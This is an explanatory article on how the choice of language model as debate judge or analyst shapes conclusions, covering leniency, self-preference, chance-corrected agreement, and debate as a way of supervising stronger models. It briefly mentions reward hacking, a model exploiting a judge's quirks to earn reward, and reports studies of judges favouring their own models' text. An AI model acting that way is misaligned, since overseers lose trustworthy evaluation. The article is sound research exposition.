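# How the choice of language model as judge or analyst affects the conclusions drawn from a debate

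## What does a language model do when it judges or analyses a debate?

Researchers now use large language models, programs that generate text from a prompt, to read debates and report on them, which people used to do. A model acts as a judge when it names the winner or scores the speeches, and as an analyst when it summarises the debate or sorts its arguments into categories for a statistical study. In both roles it works from a transcript, the full written record of what the debaters said. Two models can reach different conclusions from the same transcript. A researcher who has run only one of them will not notice the difference, and may attribute a result to the debaters when it partly reflects the choice of model.

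One source of the practice is a proposal for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AI agents against each other in a game. The agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The scheme rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

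Later experiments often replace the human judge with a weaker language model. Benchmark developers use model judges to rank debating models. Political scientists use models to summarise or code parliamentary records, and researchers in other fields use them to label large collections of text.

### Naming a winner

A model judge can give its verdict as a single letter. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue over a reading-comprehension question about a short story that the judge could not see. The judge's prompt first describes its role and explains that a program has compared every quote with the story and marked it as verified or unverified. It then gives the question, the two candidate answers, the name of the debater defending each, and the transcript. It ends by telling the judge to go through the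 strengths and weaknesses of both sides and finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". The researchers ran every transcript through the judge twice, swapping the debaters' order the second time, because order alone can change a verdict. They could also measure accuracy, since the story settles the question. Model judges were correct 76% of the time with a debate to read and 48% of the time without one.

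The wording of the prompt mattered a good deal. Under an early version, the judge gave unverified quotes as much weight as verified ones. When Khan and colleagues relabelled one debater's quotes as unverified, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. The judge gave unverified quotes less weight only after the prompt included explicit instructions about the quotation system. In practice, a judge is a model together with a prompt, so anyone who compares two models has to hold the prompt fixed.

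Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for slightly more than a verdict. The judges chose between two opposing statements about a little-known scientific or technological development and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading the debate. The first answer shows what the judge would have said without the debate, which a final verdict alone does not show. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a different format, in which one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. They found in the transcripts that some judges checked the critic's objection against the problem while others mostly repeated it without checking, a difference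 that the label does not show.

Judges may also be given different standards for deciding who won. Khan and colleagues told the judge to pick the answer most likely to be correct. In one evaluation in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a judge compared pairs of individual arguments on four criteria, including relevance, clarity and support from evidence. A debater who argues well for something false should lose when judged on correctness but may win when judged on those four criteria.

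A judge's verdicts also affect other models when they are used in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's judgement serves as the reward for another. Reward hacking means earning that reward in ways the trainers did not intend, such as by exploiting a quirk of the judge.

### Scoring speeches

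A score shows how much a speech won by and whether either speech was any good. A judge may give each speech one overall mark, or a mark for each criterion in a rubric, which is a written list of qualities to look for. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) used a rubric to settle debates among three, five or seven models over test questions with fixed answer options. If the models still disagreed after the first round, the judge (OpenAI's GPT-5-mini) gave each model's argument 0 to 5 points on eight criteria, such as factual grounding, logical structure and the handling of counterarguments, for a total out of 40. The answer whose supporters had the highest average total took the lead, and it became the result if it led again after a second round.

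Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, had six models score single replies in simulated debates. The prompt contained the issue, the argument and the counter-argument to be scored. The rubric came from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation: Quantity (enough information and no more), Quality (truth and evidence), Relation (relevance) and Manner (clarity). Each model returned a score between 0 and 1 and a brief explanation for every maxim, in a machine-readable format (JSON).

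Some designs ask for both a verdict and scores. In *DebateFlow*, by the GitHub user shippy, a model receives a four-turn transcript and a rubric, predicts the winner and scores each side. In *This House Debates AI*, by Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, human raters judged 100 Oxford-style debates between a language model and experienced human debaters. Five raters per debate named a winner and gave scores from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions.

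### Summarising and coding

A language model acting as an analyst describes a debate in prose or labels and does not pick a winner. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates, with 1,242 speeches in all. In the simplest version, the model receives every speech of a debate in one prompt and returns one summary. In another, it first fills in a template for each speech, with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments for it, any proposals and two or three quotes, and then merges the templates into a summary. A summary can leave out a speech or attribute to a speaker something they did not say. Cunningham and colleagues measure these failures separately because a model may make one often and the other rarely.

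Coding means assigning each passage to a category from a codebook, which lists the categories and the rules for applying them. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) automates even the writing of the codebook, for an index of the quality of discourse in legislative debates. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) has models identify, from the dialogue alone, which arguments support or attack which others, and compares the resulting graph with a reference graph.

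Much of the evidence on models as coders comes from material other than debates. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI applied a 17-code codebook to conversations in which a user pressures a model. The texts in *Same question, different history* (2026) are single answers to questions about history. In every case, the output is a column of codes that goes into a statistical analysis, and a reader of the published table doesn't see the coded passages.

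### One debate, two judges

Suppose two models debate the motion "Cities should ban private cars from their centres". A model from family X argues Pro and a model from family Y argues Con, where a family is a line of models from one developer. Two judges, one from each family, then score both sides out of 40, using the same transcript and prompt. The scores below are invented, and each row shows a different possible outcome.

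| Situation | X judge on Pro (X) | X judge on Con (Y) | Y judge on Pro (X) | Y judge on Con (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X judge lenient, debaters equally good | 34 | 34 | 28 | 28 |
| X judge lenient, Pro the better debater | 36 | 32 | 30 | 26 |
| X judge lenient and partial to X, Con the better debater | 37 | 35 | 27 | 29 |

In the first row, the X judge gives both its relative and Con six points more than the Y judge does. This is leniency, a tendency to score everything higher than other judges do, rather than favouritism. It harms neither side here, but it would if different judges scored different debaters and someone compared the scores. Real judges also differ in leniency. On one set of practice debates, the average scores Miyaguchi and Johnston collected ranged from 0.27 with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge to 0.41 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

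In the second row, Pro leads by four points with both judges. The X judge again scores its own family higher, but the judge from the rival family gives Pro the same lead, so the natural explanation is that Pro argued better.

The third row is the troubling one because the judges name different winners. Even after the six points of leniency are subtracted, the X judge gives Pro four more points than the Y judge does. These four points are partiality, the extra support that a particular judge gives a particular author beyond the judge's leniency and the author's quality. Only partiality is a bias in favour of someone, because a lenient judge treats both debaters alike and a strong debater earns the same lead from either judge.

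The same four scores could also mean that Pro was better by two points and the Y judge added four points for the debater from its own model family. Scores from two judges and two debaters aren't enough to tell which judge is biased. Nor can a single debate show that the bias is related to model family, since the X judge may simply favour banning cars. Having the debaters swap sides and argue the motion again makes it possible to distinguish a judge's preference for a debater from its preference for a position. Khan and colleagues also had their debaters swap answers, because some answers are easier to defend than others.

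When a judge only names winners, its leniency doesn't affect the results, because every verdict gives exactly one win. But a win can still reflect the judge's partiality as well as quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a formula that compares different judges' verdicts on answers from the same model family. The paper uses pairs of single answers, with no debate between the models that wrote them.

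### Agreement beyond chance

Now let the two judges name winners in 100 debates, and let them agree on 80. Their observed agreement is 0.80. That sounds high, but two judges who ignored the transcripts altogether would also agree quite often. If each judge names Pro in 70 debates, then two unrelated judges with the same habits would both say Pro with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both say Con with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The sum, 0.58, is the chance agreement. Cohen's kappa subtracts it and asks what share of the remaining room the judges have filled:

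kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the verdicts are. If each judge had named Pro the winner in 50 debates, the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of 0.60. If each had named Pro in 90, the judges would never have agreed on a win for Con, chance agreement would be 0.82, and kappa would fall to about −0.11.

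Published figures show the same effect. In *Same question, different history* two models from different developers sorted about 62,000 answers into "erasure" and "acknowledgment". They agreed on 97%, yet kappa was 0.60, because only about 5% of the answers were erasure. Two human researchers who compared pairs of answers for Awuni and colleagues agreed on only 66.5% of 400 items, with a kappa of 0.48. They could choose the first answer, the second or a tie, which leaves luck less to work with. A gap of thirty percentage points in raw agreement thus shrinks to 0.12 in kappa. (Scores, and groups of more than two raters, call for other measures.)

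### Reliability and validity

If the X judge and the Y judge disagree about the car motion, the cause may be chance. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can return a different verdict on a second run. One run of each judge on one debate therefore shows very little. Some researchers repeat the runs and average the results. Bilgin and colleagues ran every setting five times, and Miyaguchi and Johnston had their practice debates scored four times. Others reduce the randomness. In *Same question, different history*, both coders ran at temperature 0, the setting at which a model picks its most probable next word.

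Averaging does not remove a systematic difference between models. Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to three judges. In one pairing, a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater faced a Claude 2.1 debater and submitted the most persuasive of 16 drafts each time. The GPT-3.5-Turbo debater won 53% of the debates when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge and 42% when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

Such a gap shows that the judges differ, but researchers need to know the correct answer to tell which judge is right. Carro and colleagues knew the correct answers, and found that the same debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

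Reliability is the extent to which repeated runs or different judges give the same result, and validity is the extent to which that result is correct. A panel of judges can be reliable without being valid. Miyaguchi and Johnston describe an exchange about the shape of the Earth in which the system should have argued against a simulated user. The user wrote that the Earth is a spheroid, and the system replied with further evidence that it is. The official annotators marked the reply as failing all four maxims because it argued the user's own side. All six model judges marked it as satisfying all four, so calculating kappa among them would not have revealed the error.

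The car motion has no answer key. The best available substitute is a human anchor, a set of items that people have labelled. People's labels are uncertain too, as a kappa of 0.48 between two researchers shows.

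## How far does the verdict on a debate depend on which model judges it?

If judges favour their own text, the bias should show when a model judges a debate in which it is also a debater. Two early experiments included such debates, but their conclusions differed.

### When the judge is also a debater

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) uses debate to improve models' answers. The affirmative side proposes an answer, and the negative side is told to disagree. The judge ends the debate when it finds a correct answer, or picks one after the last round. The main task was to translate Chinese sentences that are misleading when read literally, such as one that says "eat" an enemy division but means "destroy" it. The researchers ran 200 debates for each combination of models and counted how often the judge adopted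 each side's answer.

| Affirmative | Negative | Judge | Affirmative wins | Negative wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

In 400 debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the GPT-4 judge adopted GPT-4's answer 256 times and GPT-3.5-Turbo's 129 times. Liang and colleagues concluded that a judge prefers the side built on its own model. The counts do not establish this, because GPT-4 was also the better model. It answered 51% of 200 trick arithmetic questions correctly by itself, against 26% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so an impartial judge would probably have sided with it more often too. The researchers would have needed a second judge for the same debates to separate quality from self-preference,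 which is a judge's partiality towards text it generated itself.

The side a debater argued also mattered. When GPT-4 filled all three roles, the negative side won 124 debates and the affirmative side won 67. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the task, in which the obvious answer is often wrong, so the debater who objects to it is often right. GPT-4 argued each side in half of the mixed debates, which balances out the negative side's advantage but not GPT-4's greater ability.

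Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of extra help, such as picking the most persuasive of several drafts. GPT-4-Turbo judged all 40 matches, each over 291 questions, and Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged the same transcripts. Since all three judges read the same arguments, differences between their verdicts cannot come from the quality of the debaters. If judges favoured their own text, GPT-4-Turbo should have given the GPT-4-Turbo debaters more wins than Claude 2.1 did. It gave them fewer in five of the six matches between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 debaters. The last three columns show the percentage of debates that each judge awarded to GPT-4-Turbo.

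| GPT-4-Turbo debater | Claude 2.1 debater | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | Single draft | 58.2 | 60.7 | 57.8 |
| Single draft | Draft revised after a critique | 55.0 | 56.3 | 51.6 |
| Single draft | Best of 4, then revised | 44.6 | 47.6 | 47.3 |
| Best of 4 | Best of 4, then revised | 53.4 | 52.5 | 48.1 |
| Best of 4 | Best of 8 | 51.5 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
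| Best of 16 | Best of 16 | 53.5 | 56.9 | 54.9 |

Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges rank debaters of their own base model more highly. However, GPT-4-Turbo also picked the best draft for every debater, including the Claude ones. This probably raised the win rate of a Claude debater with 16 drafts when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, which could hide any preference that judge had for its own model. Only the first row avoids this problem, because neither debater had drafts to choose from. In that row too, the Claude judge favored GPT-4-Turbo more than the GPT-4-Turbo judge did, but a gap of 2.5 points over 291 questions could easily be chance.

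The two experiments pointed in different directions partly because Liang and colleagues had a single judge for the mixed debates, so they could not separate the judge's bias from the quality of the debaters. The tasks may also have mattered. A GPT-4 judge can translate the Chinese sentence itself, and its translation will often match a GPT-4 debater's. It may then side with that debater because their answers agree, rather than because of a bias toward GPT-4's way of arguing. Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the story that the questions were about, so they had much less basis for an answer of their own. Khan and colleagues also discarded arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150 where they could, to keep a wordier model from winning on length.

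The GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters played eight matches against other models in the tournament, and in all eight the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge gave them more wins than either of the other judges did. Against the strongest version of GPT-4-Turbo, for example, they won 30% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, 25% with Claude 2.1 and 18% with GPT-4-Turbo. This could be self-preference, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5-Turbo was a poor judge. A judge that guesses in some debates pulls every win rate towards 50%, which helps whoever is losing, and the GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters were the weakest in the tournament. The same judge also produced closer results in matches between two Claude debaters. Guessing cannot lift a losing debater above 50%, but the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge put its own model above 50% only once, in the match against Claude 2.1 described earlier, and that result was too close to 50% to be strong evidence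 of self-preference.

The final rankings from all three judges had the same three debaters at the top, in slightly different orders, and were identical in the last four places. They differed more in the middle, where Claude 2.1 with 16 drafts came fourth with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The choice of judge would therefore have made little difference to a researcher looking for the best debater, but would have mattered more in comparing two mid-ranked ones.

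Very little other evidence isolates self-preference in real debates. A proper test needs debates between two different models, verdicts from both models on the same transcripts, and a measure of argument quality that comes from neither. Khan and colleagues' tournament comes close, although they did not design it for this. Several later experiments had one model argue both sides, or took the judge and the debaters from the same developer. They are informative about judges in other ways, but they cannot show whether a judge favours its own text.

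### Model judges and human raters

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with human judges on 631 opening speeches covering 76 topics. IBM had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, a system built to debate humans. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them. Automatic methods produced the other 479, some by generating text with GPT-2, an early language model, and some by stringing together arguments that people had written. The speeches averaged about 614 words. Fifteen people rated each one from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its topic. Then 23 models rated the speeches under very similar instructions.

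Sternlicht and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. The first was weighted kappa, which counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. They calculated it for pairs of human raters who had at least 50 speeches in common. Then they replaced one rater with a model, calculated kappa again, and averaged the results. A model that matches the human average could, by this measure, stand in for one of the raters.

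The second measure was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between the model's scores and the average of the 15 human scores. It shows how consistently the model and the people put pairs of speeches in the same order. Tau is 1 if they order every pair the same way and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. It uses all 631 speeches, so it is less noisy than kappa, which uses only the speeches that two raters both scored.

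The two measures favoured different judges. Larger models generally ranked the speeches more like people did, and agreement improved markedly at around 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was an exception, ranking them less well than its general ability would suggest. On kappa, some smaller models beat stronger ones. Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored above GPT-4o, and Llama-3.1-8B scored above Llama-3.1-70B, even though the 70B model ranked the speeches better. A few models reached the human level on kappa, and Qwen-2.5-72B exceeded it.

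This is because strong judges gave lower scores. Suppose people give three speeches 5, 4 and 3, and a judge gives them 4, 3 and 2. The judge ranks the speeches in the same order as people do but matches none of their scores, which lowers its kappa but not its rank correlation. Conversely, a weaker judge whose scores are spread out like people's can get a respectable kappa while often putting the wrong speech first. A correct ranking is enough to name winners, but not to count how many speeches pass a threshold.

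The strong judges were harsher on some speeches than on others. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as the human raters did, but it gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than the human raters gave them. Shifting each judge's scores by a constant would therefore not make the model's scores match the human ones. Someone who used Qwen-2.5-72B to compare human and machine debaters would have found a much wider gap than the human raters did.

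Sternlicht and colleagues offer two explanations. Stronger judges may be more decisive and exaggerate the difference between good and bad speeches. Or the human figures may look milder because they are averages across 15 people, whose quirks cancel out, while each model is a single rater. The second explanation seems less convincing because the other strong judges showed similar patterns, and quirks would not all skew results the same way.

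The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two on each topic, and gave them to five judges, the best from each model family. All five rated these speeches above those of the human experts. Two of the judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, were not rating their own text, so self-preference cannot fully explain the result.

This does not show that GPT-4.1 out-argued the experts, because the speeches also differed in format. The GPT-4.1 speeches came in neat paragraphs, with an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of recordings. When Llama-3.3-70B had to justify its scores, coherence and clarity stood out among the points in favour of GPT-4.1. Judges from every model family may score tidy text higher, and agreement between them would not reveal that bias. Human ratings of the new speeches would have helped, but Sternlicht and colleagues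 did not collect any.

When asked to justify a score in a sentence or two before giving it, most of the larger models produced slightly better rankings, but some small ones produced worse rankings, perhaps because their output became harder to read automatically. All of these results concern opening speeches, so they do not show how well a judge follows a rebuttal or notices that a debater has ignored one.

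### The judge's own leaning

A model can lean towards one side of a motion before it reads any debate, meaning that it tends to give the same answer when asked directly. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) studied this with about 900 questions that have no agreed answer, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste, unsolved scientific problems and political controversies. Several of the source datasets had answers from many people to each question, and from most of these the researchers kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

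Five models received the questions in different roles. As an answerer, a model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. In a debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third copy named a winner or declared a tie. Judges read each debate in both orders. On most kinds of question, models took sides more often when judging a debate than when answering directly. Exceptions included Llama 3.1 8B, which became more neutral after debates about social and cultural norms. A model that gives balanced answers in conversation may therefore not be a balanced judge.

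Radharapu and colleagues then had each judge also read debates by other models. Each judge's share of ties stayed fairly stable across debaters, and the researchers concluded that judges keep their initial stance regardless of which model debates.

The test does not fully support that conclusion, because Radharapu and colleagues counted ties but did not report which side won. A judge that declares 20 ties in 100 debates with every set of debaters might name the same winner every time in the other 80, or it might change its mind in half of them. The share of ties would be 20% either way. The test does show that readiness to take a side depends more on the judge than on the debate. To find out whether a judge keeps its stance, researchers would have to record its answer before the debate and compare it with the verdict, as Carro and colleagues did for their factual questions. Radharapu and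 colleagues also relate their result to research on self-preference, but a count of ties cannot show which debater a judge favours.

Even so, the judges' choices showed recognisable tendencies on questions that divide people. In moral dilemmas, they often favoured saving the greater number of lives. On scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, they tended to answer no. On political questions, including citizenship for children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants, they relied on constitutional precedent.

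Such a leaning can make the verdict useless as a measure of debating skill when the motion has no agreed answer. Suppose a judge always votes for a ban on private cars in city centres. If two debaters argue the motion twice, swapping sides in between, each wins once, even if one of them is far better. A second judge that always votes against the ban would name the opposite winner in both debates but still give each debater one win. A reader who saw only the totals would think the judges agreed. Reports of such results should therefore give the win rate for each position as well as for each debater.

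The form of the question also affects how often a judge takes sides. In an early trial, Radharapu and colleagues found that GPT-4o usually chose one of the two stances unless the prompt explicitly offered a neutral option. Judges were also generally more decisive when they compared two stances than when they scored each one separately. If a prompt requires a winner, a reader of the results cannot tell a clear win from a forced choice.

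### Contested claims with an answer key

Claims about Covid and climate change are a useful middle case because people hold strong opinions on them, but researchers can check whether they are true. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about Covid that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o argued both sides of each claim. When GPT-4o was also the judge, it was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 70.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and 70.1% for human judges.

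Two judges can be equally accurate and still reach different verdicts. If each is right on 70% of true-or-false claims, they could agree on all of them or on as few as 40%. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 58%. Rahman and colleagues report that GPT-4o and the human judges agreed on 67.9%, which is higher, but the verdict still depended on who was judging for about one claim in three. The judge could question the debaters between rounds, so two judges of the same claim did not necessarily read the same transcript.

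In Rahman and colleagues' study, changing the judge's prompt affected its accuracy more than changing the model. When they gave the GPT-4o judge the age, politics, education and Covid beliefs of people from their human study, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, even though the debaters knew nothing about this persona. Replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen model changed accuracy by less than one point. Results from two studies that use GPT-4o with different prompts may therefore differ more than results from two studies that use different models with the same prompt.

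The models did differ in consultancy, where the judge hears only a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Qwen2.5-7B was 19 points less accurate with consultancy than with debate, the largest such gap of any judge in the study, so an opponent's objections made up for much of what it could not check by itself. Across Covid and climate claims, GPT-4o did better with a strong adviser than with a weak one, while both kinds swayed Qwen2.5-7B about equally. Debate made both judges steadier, though GPT-4o remained more sensitive to whether the correct side spoke first.

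### Weak judges and strong debaters

Researchers studying how to supervise advanced AI pair a weaker judge with stronger debaters, and the results vary widely between pairs. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported experiments on programming tasks and visual logic puzzles in which GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. Debate gave less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and more accurate verdicts in only one. In nearly every condition, the judges did as well or better when they saw the proposed solutions without any speeches.

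The judges' main error was accepting wrong solutions. When GPT-5-nano compared two solutions to a programming task, it endorsed incorrect ones 30% of the time without speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right.

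They also compared verdicts on the same questions with and without speeches. Debates between two proposers changed 21% of the verdicts, and 76% of those changes made the judge less accurate. A count of wins alone would not show how often debates changed the verdict or whether those changes improved accuracy.

Elasky and colleagues later tested five pairs in a format with one proposer and one critic, and found a clear benefit in three. The table shows the gain over consultancy in points of macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the claims.

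| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

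In the two pairs without a benefit, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues say a benefit also requires a critic that is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, which neither pair had. Because both conditions failed together, we cannot tell from this experiment which matters more, and five pairs is a small sample. Simpler instructions for the judge also reduced the gain in the first row from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

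The judges that benefited from debate started with different weaknesses. Without speeches, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash accepted too many wrong solutions, while Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct ones. Debate reduced both kinds of error. After reading the critic, all three judges came within three points of the critic's score, so the quality of their verdicts depended heavily on the choice of critic.

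The judge, the debaters and sometimes the task all change from one row to the next, so it is hard to say how much of the variation is due to the judge. Liang and colleagues changed the judge and the debaters separately, using GPT-3.5-Turbo and the weaker Vicuna-13b. In that experiment, the choice of debaters mattered more than the choice of judge. Better debaters raised the quality of the final translation by 3.3 to 4.0 points on an automatic scale, and a better judge raised it by 0.5 to 1.2.

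Every judge in the five pairs also came from the same developer as its debaters. If the judges favoured text from their own developer's models, the bias would affect every row, leaving no unaffected result for comparison. The two logic pairs used the same 120 problems, so researchers could test for this bias by swapping the judges, with Gemini 3 Flash judging the Opus debates and Opus 4.5 judging the Gemini debates. The correct solutions are known, so they could check whether each judge accepts more wrong answers from its own developer's model than the other judge does.

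## Do models favour their own text, or is their own text better?

A judge that picks its own text 70% of the time may be biased towards it, or it may have written the better text in 70% of the pairs. Quality is a confound because it can produce the same pattern as bias. This is why Liang and colleagues could not establish self-preference from their mixed debates.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is the origin of the modern claim that models favour their own text. It reported that GPT-4 and other models preferred their own summaries of news articles, and that the preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. Several groups have since tried to establish how much of this preference is bias and how much reflects better text, often by correcting a weakness in an earlier method. They studied single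 answers, such as summaries, translations and programs, and none used debates.

### Tasks with known answers

An answer key shows whether a judge picked the right answer to a mathematics problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 mathematics problems, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions and a set of short programming tasks. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The paper calls self-preference legitimate when the judge picks its own correct answer, and harmful when it picks its own wrong answer over a correct one.

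Models that solved more problems picked their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 across the three tasks. They were also more accurate judges. When Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own solution to a mathematics problem that only one of the two models had solved, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was correct, it still picked its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions.

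These figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. In the following hypothetical example, there are 100 problems, and exactly one of the two answers to each is correct.

| Judge's own answer | Problems | Judge picks its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 76 |
| Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 88 |

This judge chose its own answer in 88 of 100 cases. According to the answer key, its answer was correct in 80, so the excess is only 8 percentage points. Of the 88 verdicts in its own favour, 76 (86%) were right. But in the 20 cases where its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 12 times (60%). A researcher who reported only one of these figures could make the judge look either fair or badly biased.

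### Tasks without an answer key

Most texts that people give to a model judge have no answer key, so the researcher needs another measure of quality. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used "gold judgments" from three models that were not under test (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Their DBG score is the score that a judge gives its own response minus the gold judgment of the same response. If a response is better, both numbers rise and the difference stays the same.

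When judges give scores, subtracting the reference judges' scores from those a model gives its own responses can confuse leniency with self-preference. A model that scores all responses more generously than the reference judges do will appear to favour its own. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how it scores other models' responses too.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, included both comparisons in one regression, a formula that estimates how much each of several factors adds to a score:

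judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + (judge's sensitivity × human score) + self-bias + family bias + criterion effect + error

The human score represents the quality of the answer, and the sensitivity describes how closely the judge's score follows it. The self-bias term applies only when the judge scores its own answer. The family term applies only when a related model wrote the answer, which keeps favouritism towards related models out of the self-bias estimate. The criterion effect allows for general differences between judges and people on a criterion, such as judges scoring conciseness more harshly. In the researchers' example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-bias of 0.25 scores two answers that people rate at 0.5. It gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

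Nine models answered 596 prompts, which asked for summaries or posed open-ended questions. Three trained people rated each answer on up to six criteria, and the same nine models then acted as judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bias, while Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had almost none. Llama 3 8B had a clearly negative self-bias, mainly because it marked its own answers down for faithfulness to the source, where the human raters saw little difference between models. The effects were small, around 0.02, when most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about that far apart, so the bias could change which of them scored higher.

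The regression controls for quality only as far as the human scores capture it, and it has no term for the model that wrote the answer. If GPT-4o's answers are better than the human scores suggest, the regression counts the extra quality as GPT-4o's self-bias. This is plausible because the human raters' agreement was low after correction for chance (0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa), even though all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with ratings from models of an uninvolved family in place of the human scores. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers, and Llama 3 8B was still biased against its own. Adding answer length to the regression changed almost nothing.

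Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested newer models on a task that involved none of their own wording. Ten models each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, such as events or characters, and repeated the task 30 times. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models'. The gap was 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7, while xAI's Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower.

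Nearly every judge put Kimi K2.6's selections among the best, so these gaps may reflect differences in quality, even though they look like strong biases in both directions. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for each judge's leniency and the average quality of each model's selections, the mean self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average can be near zero even if individual judges lean in opposite directions, and a further analysis did find large differences between judges. The design also cannot detect whether judges prefer their own phrasing or way of arguing, which they would encounter in a debate.

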